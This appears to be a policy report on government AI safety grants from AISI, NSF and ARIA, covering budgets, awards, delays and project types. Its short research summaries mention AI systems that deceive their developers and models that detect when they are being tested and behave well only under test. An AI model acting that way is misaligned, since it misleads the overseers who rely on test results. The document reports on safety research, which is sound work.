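LawZero is a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build an AI system that is safe by design. In the first of its project's two parts, the system tracks where each piece of web text came from and how far to trust it. An ordinary language model learns from a conspiracy theorist's post in much the same way as from a textbook. This system should instead learn that a particular person made the claim, which is true even if the claim is false. The UK AI Security Institute expects this to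 reduce the risk that the system picks up bad habits from the people who wrote its training text.

The second part splits reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can read the exchange. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. It should answer questions without pursuing aims of its own, because a system with no aims has no motive to deceive. However, the written exchange may not reflect what the components are really computing, in which case people could read all of it and still be misled.

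Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is a separate job from scoring proposals. AISI had said that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but it did not explain in its announcement how it had handled the application from an organisation that Bengio founded.

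The economists Bergemann and Morris study mechanism design, the design of rules that produce a desired outcome even when everyone acts in their own interest. A standard example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders gain nothing by understating what the item is worth to them, so the seller learns the true values without having to trust them. A developer who is unsure of an AI system's aims would similarly like rules that make honest behaviour the system's best option. AISI's questions for economists included how to get useful information out of a system known to be deceptive.

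One part of their project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. Another part studies what they call memory design. Developers can choose what an AI system remembers, which nobody can do with human employees or witnesses. In a hypothetical example, a developer could ask a system the same question twice, erase its memory in between, and compare the answers. A human suspect would remember the first interview and repeat the same story. How much this kind of theory will help depends on whether AI systems respond to incentives as consistently as the agents in economic models do, which is an open question.

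Jiang's project is about failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests. A developer who tries 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, yet a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods that other fields use for rare events. Kong, the second Alberta statistician, will study what developers can do after a failure is discovered. The project will test whether they can correct bad behaviour with further training while the model is in use, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where both statisticians are fellows. Kong wants to establish when such corrections are trustworthy and when developers need a more basic safeguard.

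The German team works on models that detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only under test, its results mislead the developer about how it will behave in public use. The researchers plan to publish tools for measuring and suppressing this awareness, along with methods for deliberately training models with the flaw so that others can study it. The ELLIS Institute expects the DSIT-funded grant to support five full-time researchers for two years. This is at least four times as long as AISI had recommended for projects it funded directly, so AISI evidently did not treat the recommendation as a limit.

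Some grantees also have other funders, which AISI allowed as long as applicants declared them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on the training stage between a model's initial training and its final adjustment, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In such cases it is hard to judge how much work the government grant made possible, because the philanthropic funder might have paid for all of it otherwise.

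### How many winners were new to alignment?

AISI did not say in its announcement how many lead researchers were new to the field. Two tests can give a rough estimate for the ten projects above.

A project counts as experienced if its leads or their organisation already specialised in AI safety, or if one of its leads had won a grant in an earlier alignment round from Open Philanthropy, which recommended $15.7 million for work on deep learning systems. The three experienced projects are LawZero's, the German team's, and the one that Silverstein shares with Ganguli, who had won one of the Open Philanthropy grants. A project counts as new if it meets neither condition and its leads come from economics or physics. The two new projects are Kahn's and the one led by Bergemann and Morris.

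The leads of the remaining five work in statistics, computer science or management science, and neither test shows whether they had studied alignment before. Between two and seven of the ten projects are therefore newcomer projects. Seven is probably too high, since a researcher can publish on alignment for years without holding a grant from Open Philanthropy. The same proportions would give 12 to 42 newcomer projects out of 60, but that range is too wide to be much use, and AISI may have favoured unusual projects when it picked examples to publicise.

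Even at the low end, a head count of alignment researchers in early 2025 would have understated how many people were able to use this money, because it would have left out economists like Bergemann and Morris.

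## What did calls run by other public bodies draw?

NSF opened its call 15 months before the UK announced AISI's systemic safety grants. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, has committed about £109 million to two programmes, one on safe AI and one on secure AI agents. That is four times what AISI's Alignment Project awarded. Both agencies have said much less than AISI about their applicants, so their records are useful mainly for seeing how a call's wording and selection method affect who gets the money.

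### What NSF asked of applicants

NSF ran its programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, jointly with philanthropists. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the *Effective Altruism Forum*, described a year of negotiation before the announcement. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million for NSF to pass on to researchers, so at most $15 million of the planned $20 million was federal money. Open Philanthropy already funded a lot of alignment work and might have spent its share on similar research anyway, though probably on different people.

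The donors had little control over which projects NSF chose. NSF let them observe the review and read anonymized reviewer comments, but it made the decisions itself and barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal. The Alignment Project later gave its outside funders more say.

NSF planned to spend $10 million at each of two deadlines, 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. It offered "Foundation" grants of up to $800,000 over three years and "Synergy" grants of up to $1.5 million over four. At each deadline it expected to fund up to five Foundation projects and four Synergy projects. Those nine grants would total exactly $10 million at their maximum size, so NSF had more or less settled the number of awards in advance, as AISI later did for the systemic safety grants.

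The length of these grants matters more than their size. A professor with three or four years of funding can recruit a doctoral student and pay for most of the student's research, which nobody could do with a 12-month systemic safety grant. NSF's call was therefore a better test of whether government money can bring new people into the field. It didn't show what companies might do, because only US universities, colleges and non-profit research organisations could apply.

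Each proposal had to contain four labelled sections, and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one without reviewing it. Suppose a team wanted to study a robot that delivers medicine in a hospital (an invented example). The sections would work as follows:

- *Components.* The team describes the parts of the robot that learn from data, such as the network that recognises people in camera images, and says why they suit the job.
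- *Rationale.* The team states in plain language what safety means for the whole robot and why it matters. It might promise that the robot never comes within half a metre of a person while moving faster than walking pace.
- *Safety Plan.* The team lists the conditions under which the promise holds, such as adequate lighting, and offers an at least partly automated way to establish how far the robot keeps it.
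- *Validation.* The team explains how it will check all this in simulations, prototypes or real systems. For a Synergy project, an experiment on an actual system was compulsory.

NSF ruled out projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy. It also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, which probably excluded most work on jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a chatbot ignore its restrictions. Reverse-engineering a trained model to find unexpected behaviour was within scope.

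These rules suit the hospital robot much better than they suit a chatbot. An engineer can define a safe distance in a line of mathematics, but nobody has a comparable definition of harmful medical advice. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop for NSF's grantees and other researchers. It describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and clinical recommendations than for robots, and adds that formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning.

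NSF accepted experimental evidence as well as proofs, and it explicitly included general-purpose models that others build on, so language model researchers could apply. But the four sections would have been much easier to complete for someone who had spent years proving that drones stay out of forbidden airspace than for someone studying why language models flatter their users, who would first have had to devise a specification.

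### The first 11 projects

NSF funded 11 projects from the first deadline for $10.9 million, an average of about $991,000. They involved 15 institutions, and six were joint projects. The table below groups the projects based on NSF's short summaries, and a few could go in either of the first two rows.

| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots, power grids and other autonomous systems | 6 | Finding rare traffic situations in which self-driving software fails (Virginia) |
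| General methods for safe machine learning | 3 | Detecting data unlike anything seen in training (Wisconsin-Madison) |
| Generative AI | 2 | Mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT keep to their intended behaviour (Harvard) |

A project by Illinois and South Carolina is typical of the first row. Its researchers call their design "Data-enabled Simplex", after an older idea in control engineering. In a Simplex system, a complicated controller drives or flies the vehicle, and a simple one that engineers trust takes over when the vehicle is about to leave the safe region. The complicated controller can then be a neural network that nobody fully understands, provided that the switch happens in time. The project aims to let such systems learn and adapt when they meet obstacles and changes their designers did not foresee.

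Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State are working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Most such systems learn to maximise the average reward, which can hide a rare disaster. A hypothetical driving policy that loses one point on every trip has the same average as one that loses nothing on 999 trips and 1,000 points in a crash on the thousandth. A distributional method learns the whole range of possible outcomes, so it can tell the two policies apart and avoid the second. Arizona State's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists $750,000 for its part of the project, from October 2023 to September 2027.

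Only the two projects on generative AI are clearly close to alignment. Harvard's is about keeping a system to its intended behaviour, which is alignment research. The other, by UCLA and Illinois, will develop ways to check and enforce constraints on what a model generates, and NSF's summary lists aligning AI systems with human values among several benefits. Depending on whether the second project counts, one or two of the 11 are alignment research. That is a similar share to the UK's systemic safety grants, although NSF's call was about the AI systems themselves.

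Alur and colleagues wrote that most of the grantees came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, which are physical systems controlled by software, such as cars and power grids. The organisers of the workshop, held in Philadelphia in February 2025, wanted other perspectives, so they also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models.

Researchers on language models may have applied for NSF's money and lost to people whose projects fitted the four sections better. The timing was also poor, because the first deadline came only six months after ChatGPT's release, when many academics had barely begun to work on such systems. NSF's announcement did not include a list of applicants by field, which would show whether language-model researchers lacked interest or were turned down.

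It did not give the number of proposals either, so the success rate can't be calculated. Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division for information and intelligent systems, told Federal News Network that the agency had received what appeared to be "some really fantastic proposals". The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, called the grant competitive and noted that "only 11 projects" had won. Neither said how many proposals there were, and a programme's officials and winners would be likely to praise it whatever the number.

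The number of awards is slightly better evidence. NSF expected to make nine awards but made 11, spending $900,000 more than the first year's budget. It would have had little reason to exceed its plan if it had been struggling to find good proposals. NSF therefore probably thought at least 11 proposals were worth funding in 2023, though the exact number is unknown.

### The second round

The second cohort is harder to trace. Alur and colleagues confirm that NSF selected grantees in both 2023 and 2024 but do not give the number of awards. NSF asked applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", the programme's initials, so three projects can be identified from other public records.

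The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* has a listed award of $1,499,417 from 30 August 2024, just under the $1.5 million limit for a Synergy project. Judging by the title, its researchers want robots to learn safe behaviour by watching humans, so that the robots can help older people live at home.

Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech won $400,000 to combine two kinds of reinforcement learning: one that builds a model of the world to predict the results of an action, and one that learns directly from experience which actions work. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* describes using the learned model to predict how well a safe policy will behave, then adjusting the system's actions. A drone could use this to stay on course in strong wind, or to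 avoid a telephone pole without waiting for a human.

Tianyi Zhang at Purdue leads the third project, on finding and repairing faults in self-driving software when a collision is close. CPS-VO, an online community for research on cyber-physical systems, lists it under the title *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*. The listing says the project runs from October 2024 to September 2027 but does not give the amount of funding.

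The projects in these records are also easy to miscount. The same listing labels Georgia Tech's award "Collaborative Research", NSF's term for a project split into separate awards at different universities. The whole project therefore cost more than $400,000, and a count of awards would include it at least twice. A second CPS-VO list appears to place the Purdue project under a researcher at George Mason University, so a count by university might include it as a fourth project.

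The two known award amounts total $1.9 million, compared with the $10 million NSF had planned for the year. These records cover few of the awards, so the gap isn't evidence that NSF spent less than it intended. All three projects are about robots, vehicles or control, like most of the first cohort, but three projects are too few to show whether the second round drew more people who work on language models.

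NSF has since archived the programme's page, which lists no successor. Alur and colleagues argued for more of this kind of funding, writing that safety is an especially suitable subject for academics with government grants because companies find it hard to make money from it. They wanted a broader programme than the first that would bring specialists in formal methods together with researchers in learning theory, foundation models and how people use AI. One of the workshop's four discussion groups covered attacks and defences, which NSF's call had left out.

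### How ARIA builds a programme

At ARIA, a programme director picks a goal, divides the work into technical areas and looks for teams whose contributions fit together, whereas a conventional funder ranks proposals and pays for the best until the money runs out. The theory teams in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, for example, are meant to produce one joint document, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as a dissertation-length definition of a set of mathematical languages.

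Under this system, ARIA can fund a good proposal that fills a gap over an excellent one that overlaps with another team's work. A complete count of its applications would therefore be a weaker guide to their quality than AISI's counts are, and ARIA's programme pages don't give one.

The theory teams include researchers at Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn, and two independent researchers, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, each listed as a project lead. Most of the teams work in abstract mathematics or computer science, in areas such as category theory, which studies how structures fit together. Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety is unusual because it is alignment theory in the narrow sense.

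### The changes of plan in Safeguarded AI

ARIA allocated £59 million to Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it, by requiring the system to prove that its output was safe.

One use ARIA had in mind was controlling an electricity grid. Engineers would first write a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves. They would then write a specification, such as a rule that the voltage must stay within certain limits. An AI system would design a controller and supply a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model, and a simple program would check the proof. The proof would cover every situation in the model, including those that nobody would have thought to test. But if the real grid can do something that the engineers left out of the model, the proof does not cover it.

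The programme had three technical areas. The first was for tools, including mathematical languages and software for writing models and checking proofs. The second was for the machine learning needed to make AI systems good at using those tools. The third was for tests in areas such as energy, telecoms and clinical trials.

ARIA had reserved £18 million of the £59 million for the second area and meant to award it to a single non-profit organisation. It ran the competition in two phases. In the first, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for the second phase, and the winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

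ARIA cancelled the competition without choosing a winner. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team, which made such a team much less valuable than when the programme began. He told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

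Here the funder decided that it could not spend a large sum well on the purpose it had announced. By Dalrymple's account, AI had changed faster than the plan, and the problem was the value of the work rather than a lack of applicants or the quality of the teams. The same thing could happen to any alignment grant that takes a year to arrange and two or three to carry out, and the risk is higher for larger grants and narrower aims.

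ARIA kept the £18 million and moved it to the tools in its revised statement of the programme's aims, the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*. It then cancelled a planned second call in the third area, for trials in sectors such as energy, according to an earlier version of its *Safeguarded AI* page from mid-2026. The existing first-phase projects would run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extending a few. One first-phase project, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where AI with safety guarantees would be useful.

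ARIA made this second change because its earlier plan depended on developers keeping dangerous AI systems behind a gatekeeper, which would release only outputs with a proof of safety. ARIA had hoped to show that people could use the systems this way instead of through an open-ended chat service. By 2026, however, it thought that highly capable models were likely to be openly available and that countries were less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. It decided to use the tools to defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks instead.

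Dalrymple moved to an advisory role around this time. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the beginning, replaced him.

Safeguarded AI has moved from the safety of AI systems towards systemic safety. Dalrymple's leading example in late 2025 was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works, which would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall would be valuable whether or not anyone's AI system is aligned. Work on the tools continues and may still help people to oversee AI systems that do research. But a good deal of the £59 million is for secure software, so counting the whole sum as government spending on alignment would overstate that spending.

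The advantage of this freedom to change course is that ARIA could redirect almost a third of a programme's money after a few conversations. AISI and NSF had no comparable way to move money once they had signed agreements for separate projects. But such changes can hurt applicants. Although the first-phase teams were paid for their time, they had planned an organisation around an £18 million grant that was then no longer available, and they may be slower to do so again.

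### The cybersecurity call

ARIA opened its new call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), in May 2026 with two tracks. "Blue teams" build pieces of critical software and use AI to help prove them secure, and a "red team" attacks the results. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* puts the call at £20 million. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice from a government-backed business network, lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each blue team and £2 million to £3 million for the red team. If the £20 million covers both tracks, it would pay for one red team and between four and seven blue teams.

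Even the smallest of these blue-team grants is more than 12 times the maximum systemic safety grant. A few grants of this size are much easier to administer than a hundred small ones, but few organisations can use that much money well. ARIA wanted teams that combined security engineering, formal proof and AI-assisted work. It presumably expected many applicants to lack at least one of these skills, because it set up an online platform where they could look for partners. The call may face a shortage of people who can work together across these subjects, which counting the specialists in each subject would not reveal.

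The first deadline was 1 July 2026. ARIA then reopened the blue-team track as a rolling call with quarterly reviews, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing later gave 31 October as the next cut-off. By early December, ARIA had not named the winners of the first round. The rolling call could mean the first round left money unspent, or that it went well enough for ARIA to want more.

ARIA has said that it expects to fund only a small number of projects through the rolling call and may make no award in a given quarter. This is sensible for a funder that doesn't know how many good applicants exist. Officials running a rolling call can wait for better applications, as long as the Treasury lets them keep the money, whereas a fixed deadline and a budget to spend by the end of the year put them under pressure to fund the best of whatever arrives.

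### Scaling Trust

ARIA's other programme, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million for research on AI agents that deal with one another on people's behalf. If one person's agent negotiates a contract with another's, each side needs some assurance that the other is what it claims to be and will do what it agrees to. The programme covers software to provide this assurance, the underlying theory, and a competition in which agents and tools face adversaries. Most of the work is on security between agents, regardless of the agents' aims, so little of it is alignment research.

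ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) had a deadline of 24 March 2026 and offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for three to 18 months. ARIA hoped to fund four to six teams for software tools, and three research centres and another four to 12 teams for theory.

ARIA's *Funded projects* page for Scaling Trust lists seven projects on tools, one more than the planned maximum. University researchers lead or co-lead three of them. Amanda Prorok at Cambridge, for example, is working on watermarks hidden in the way a robot moves, which would let others check what is controlling it. For theory, ARIA started with only two teams, though it had planned for at least seven, including the centres. The two teams' subjects include whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself, and "self-proving" models that give a checkable proof with each answer.

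The shortfall in theory is the closest ARIA's record comes to showing limited capacity. Good theorists who know both cryptography and AI are rare, and a research centre takes longer to set up than a software project. But ARIA described these teams as a starting cohort and planned to add others every quarter, so some of the missing teams may have joined later. ARIA may also have applied a stricter standard to theory proposals, or found that they overlapped. If all nine teams received the maximum grant, they would cost £27 million, leaving at least about £20 million for the competition, later teams and running the programme.

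The table lists the calls for which NSF or ARIA stated a sum. "No figure" means the funder gave no number on its call or results pages.

| Call | Announced sum | Applications | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, May 2023 deadline | $10 million | No figure | 11 projects, for $10.9 million |
| NSF, January 2024 deadline | $10 million | No figure | At least 3 projects, for at least $1.9 million |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI, machine learning | £18 million | No figure | None (cancelled after a first phase for up to 5 teams) |
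| ARIA, Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | £20 million | No figure | Not announced by early December 2026 |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million for the whole programme | No figure | 9 teams in the starting cohort |

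## How much of the announced money was awarded and paid, and how fast?

The latest official figures for the three UK funds add up to about £40 million. More than half of the systemic safety money was apparently never awarded as grants under that programme. AISI has not said how much of the Challenge Fund it awarded. The Alignment Project's total includes a large amount of private money.

| Fund | Announced | Awarded | Paid |
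|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £8.5 million | At most £4 million | No figure |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | No figure | No figure |
| Alignment Project | Over £15 million, later over £27 million | Over £27 million, by AISI's later wording | No figure |

The £4 million is a calculation (20 grants at the £200,000 limit), and the other sums are official figures. "No figure" means that AISI and DSIT did not give one in their announcements or in the performance and financial reviews of DSIT's latest annual report.

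### The second phase of the systemic grants

The government planned to award the larger systemic grants later. When ministers announced the programme in May 2024, Computer Weekly reported that the most promising proposals would grow into longer projects and might get further funding. The call offered "seed grants", with "more substantial awards" to follow in future rounds, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge University. When applicants asked how to get these larger awards, the AI Safety Institute said it would release more information at a later date.

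The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted the results of the first 20 projects to guide the second phase, but the projects were due to run until February 2026, so it could not have had all the results before then. In August 2025 AISI was still calling the scheme "Phase 1". There is no public sign that it had opened a second phase by December 2026, ten months after the projects were due to finish.

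If it never did, at least £4.5 million of the £8.5 million did not go to systemic safety grants. This is weak evidence about whether good projects were available, because AISI didn't invite any. The money may have moved to the Challenge Fund, which opened a month after the first projects started, with a similar total and the same £200,000 limit per grant. This is a guess, and AISI has never described the two funds as connected.

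Systemic grants and Alignment Project grants also covered costs slightly differently. For systemic grants, UKRI paid the lead British organisation, which passed on any share due to partners abroad. UKRI's default was to pay 80% of the full cost of subcontracted work, so the lead organisation would have had to find £10,000 of a £50,000 subcontract itself. The Alignment Project covers 100% of eligible costs.

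### The Challenge Fund's £5 million

UKAuthority reported that AISI would decide on each Challenge Fund application within 12 weeks of receiving it. Someone who applied on the last day, 1 August 2025, should have had an answer by 24 October. AISI has had more than a year since then to publish the results.

The official notice on Contracts Finder gives little information about awards or timing. It labels the opportunity "closed", which can mean either that the department is still considering applicants or that it received no suitable offers. The notice lists 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date, so the date is probably a placeholder and poor evidence of when anyone began work.

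The awarded total could be anything up to £5 million, though zero seems unlikely because over a hundred people had applied by the summer and AISI kept the fund open for another two months.

Under the AI Security Institute's timetable, applicants would wait eight to ten weeks for a decision, and projects would start within two weeks of signing. The first monthly payment would come at least a month after the start. If everything had gone to plan and signing had taken a few days, a researcher who applied on the opening day in March 2025 could have expected money in late June or July.

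### Whether the £27 million was available or awarded

Officials have described the Alignment Project's total in three ways. On 20 February 2026 the UK government announced that over £27 million was "now available", backing about 60 projects. Two weeks later, the AI minister mentioned a consortium "distributing up to £27m" in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question about preparing for a loss of control over AI. The AI Security Institute has since written on the fund's website that it awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round.

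A total can't be both "up to" and "over" £27 million, unless the difference is due to rounding or the coalition found more money between the two statements. The number of projects rose from 60 to "over 60", so AISI may have signed a few more agreements. Whoever updated the website may also have given the size of the pool as the amount awarded.

The awarded figure is at least plausible, because sixty projects sharing £27 million would average £450,000 each, well inside the range of £50,000 to £1 million. The four Canadian projects got about £90,000 each for their first year, so the other 56 would have to average about £476,000. The safest reading is that £27 million was the size of the pool and that AISI and its partners have promised most or all of it.

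That total may combine cash grants, computing credits and investment in companies, and none of the announcements gives a breakdown. If it includes the full £5 million of Amazon credits that the UK government mentioned at the launch, the rest comes to £22 million, or about £367,000 per project. Investors may get their money back, so investment isn't spending in the same sense as a grant. Credits are the hardest to value because teams may not use them all. If a team uses £40,000 of the £100,000 of credits it receives, it has had £40,000 of help, but the coalition could report either figure.

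### Public and private money

The announcements don't break the total down by funder either, so we can only calculate an upper limit on the government's share. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's contribution as $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. That leaves at most £21.4 million, or 79% of the pool, from all the public bodies in the coalition combined. If the pool also includes the full £5 million of Amazon credits, the public share falls to at most £16.4 million, or 61%.

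The true share is probably lower still, because the announcements don't state how much Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and several other private backers gave. We can't calculate a useful minimum for the share, because the only public contribution with a published value is Canada's C$1 million (about £550,000).

Quoting £27 million as British government spending on alignment therefore overstates it by at least a fifth of that total, and possibly by much more.

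The list of coalition members also does not reliably show who gave money. It includes Renaissance Philanthropy as a partner, but OpenAI describes Renaissance's role as helping to administer OpenAI's grant, so Renaissance may have given no money of its own.

OpenAI wrote that its money would not influence the selection process and would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the average of £450,000 per project, its £5.6 million would cover about 12 projects. This suggests the size of the first round had not been settled when OpenAI joined, which may partly explain why the results were late.

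### The delay in announcing the winners

The AI Security Institute planned to tell applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November 2025, three to five weeks after the deadline for full proposals. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 18 weeks after that deadline and 13 weeks after the last planned date.

Applicants may have had a shorter wait than the announcement date suggests. AISI did not say in the announcement when it had told the winners, and ministers had a reason to delay the news until the international AI summit in India, where they released it. Some teams could have had their agreements by Christmas.

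*Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a forum post written while applications were open, reported that the coalition hoped to distribute its initial £15 million within six months. The announcement came a little under seven months after the launch, a few weeks late by that informal target. If "distribute" meant paying the money out, the coalition missed the target by much more. The post isn't very reliable, though, since it names Google DeepMind as a collaborator and the official lists do not.

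The UK AI Security Institute reported £12 million in additional funding along with the results, which made the pool 80% larger than at launch. The extra money may have made the three-month wait worthwhile for the funder, but less so for a team whose researcher's contract ran out in December.

Both AISI and the government also said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. AISI has since backed away from this, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Neither had attached a sum to the second round, so its absence leaves no announced money unspent. But promised follow-ups to two of AISI's three funds, including this one, had not appeared by December 2026, so a professor would have good reason to be cautious about building a group around AISI's money.

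### The financial year and the length of projects

AISI advised that projects it funded directly should last four to six months and the coalition's projects in general six to 24 months, but neither range was a strict limit. One applicant seems to have found this confusing and asked about a "4-18 month project duration", which matches neither range.

AISI did not explain the difference, but the government's annual budget is a likely cause. Unlike a private donor, DSIT has to agree its funding with the Treasury and Parliament each year, and it can't simply keep whatever it has not spent by 31 March, when the UK financial year ends.

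The planned dates roughly fit this explanation. A winner who heard on 5 November and signed at once could have started by 19 November and finished a four-month project on 19 March, 12 days before the financial year ended. A six-month project would have run into the next one. AISI also seemed to have the financial year in mind. When applicants asked about starting in March 2026, it preferred an earlier start but gave alignment with a future financial year as an example of a good reason for delay.

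The February announcement would have been too late for any such plan. A winner who received an agreement on 20 February had two weeks to sign it and about two more to begin work, which puts the start at about 20 March. The first monthly payment would then arrive in late April at the earliest. Unless the winners had started before the announcement or AISI paid some of them in advance, nearly all the spending fell in or after the financial year that began in April 2026.

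By then AISI's own budget was more secure. DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026 lists £240 million for AISI in a four-year settlement starting in April 2026 (DSIT, 2026). A longer budget makes it easier to promise a two-year grant, which may be why the German team got two years of DSIT money despite the advice to keep projects short.

### Hiring a postdoc for a six-month grant

Short projects are awkward for universities because hiring takes time. Suppose a university wins a six-month grant that begins on 1 January. The grant pays for one postdoctoral researcher at £6,000 a month, or £36,000 in total, and the university needs three months to hire someone. (These numbers are invented.)

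| Plan | Months of research | Spent by 31 March | Spent in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire from January, with a fixed end on 30 June | 3 | £0 | £18,000 |
| Allow three months for hiring and finish on 30 September | 6 | £0 | £36,000 |
| Use a researcher already on the staff | 6 | £18,000 | £36,000 |

If the end date is fixed, a university that has to hire a researcher does half the research and leaves half the money unspent, although nobody has done anything wrong. Extending the project to allow for hiring fixes both problems, but the university will still have spent nothing by 31 March. Only a university with a researcher already available will have started spending by then.

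At a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) webinar in August 2025, one applicant pointed out that starting two weeks after the decision left no time to recruit, and that any delay in hiring would shorten the research. AISI replied that teams could build recruitment into the project's timeline, and that it would not reject a strong proposal just because the team needed to hire. Another applicant asked whether it was better to budget for postdocs or for the professor's own time, and AISI said it had no preference. It was also willing to delay the start for new faculty members who were still putting a team together.

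These were sensible answers to the timing problem, but they do less about the length of the job, since a six-month post is even less attractive to a good postdoc than the one-year posts under the systemic grants. Doctoral students are no easier to fit in, because the grant could pay for a student's work on the project but AISI did not intend it to cover a full four-year PhD.

AISI published the answers on 13 August, four weeks before the deadline. In the main guidance, projects were still expected to begin within two weeks of signing. Some researchers who read only that guidance may have decided not to apply, or asked for less money than they could have used with more time to hire.

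### What monthly payment in arrears does to a budget

Payment in arrears is harder on a host when the same grant is spent over a shorter period. A grant of £300,000 spent evenly comes to £12,500 a month over 24 months, or £50,000 a month over six. If the host is reimbursed a month after each month ends, it will at times be owed two months of costs, which is £25,000 for the longer project and £100,000 for the shorter one.

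AISI's other terms put more of the risk on the host. AISI typically did not negotiate the funding agreement, which would end if the lead researcher moved to another university. If a team could not complete its project, AISI might ask for part of the money back.

Payments on a long grant can continue for years after the award. If a two-year Alignment Project grant began on 20 March 2026 and the project spends it at a steady rate, AISI should have paid about a third of it by early December, after eight full months. The last payment would be due in spring 2028. A six-month project that began on the same day should have received all its money by about October 2026.

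### AISI's budget and DSIT's accounts

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. The four-year settlement averages £60 million a year, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Neither figure includes the extra £120 million that the Treasury promised in October 2026.

AISI spends most of its budget on its own work and a fairly small part on grants. Its budget for the three financial years from April 2025 is about £186 million before the new money. If AISI paid the full £4 million for systemic safety, the full £5 million for the Challenge Fund and all the Alignment Project money that did not come from OpenAI, its grants would total £30.4 million, or 16% of that budget. The real share must be lower, because other funders also contributed to the Alignment Project.

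DSIT's annual report does not show how much of the grant money was paid out. Its performance report and financial review contain no separate figure for AISI's spending or its grants. The whole £27 million would be less than 0.2% of the £15.5 billion DSIT spent in the year.

The report's explanation of unspent money is no more useful. DSIT's AI group spent £21.3 million less than its capital budget, which the department attributed to a supercomputer project. The department as a whole underspent its capital budget by £132.4 million, and the commentary explains only about £100 million of that. The remainder could include a few million pounds of unspent safety grants that the report doesn't mention.

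Records of individual payments are spread across several organisations. UKRI paid the systemic grants, and CIFAR pays Canada's share of the Alignment Project. OpenAI's money may pass through Renaissance Philanthropy. If so, it would not appear in the government's grants register or departments' monthly spending lists, which cover public money. DSIT's records should include the grants that AISI funds directly, at least for the early months.

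Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UKRI would go to a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. So a two-year grant that AISI signed in early 2026 will probably appear in the accounts of two departments.

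## What does a count of applications measure?

An application mainly shows that somebody thought a grant was worth applying for, so the number of applications can double without any increase in the number of good projects. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project's winners, it called interest in the first round "extraordinary" and said the scale and breadth of applications "give us optimism about what the field can achieve with sustained support". The round drew over 800 applications, of which 60 won, but those figures alone don't show that the field could make good use of much more money.

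### Why the count goes up and down

The length of the form probably matters most. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which applicants to Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, spent 27 days on a single-stage application. Suppose a researcher would give up 100 days of work for a guaranteed grant, and a shorter form takes two days. Leaving aside any second stage, the 27-day proposal is worth writing only if she puts her chance of winning above 27%, but the two-day form is worth filling in at anything over 2%. The short form therefore also attracts everyone who puts their chance between 2% and 27%, which could be a lot of people.

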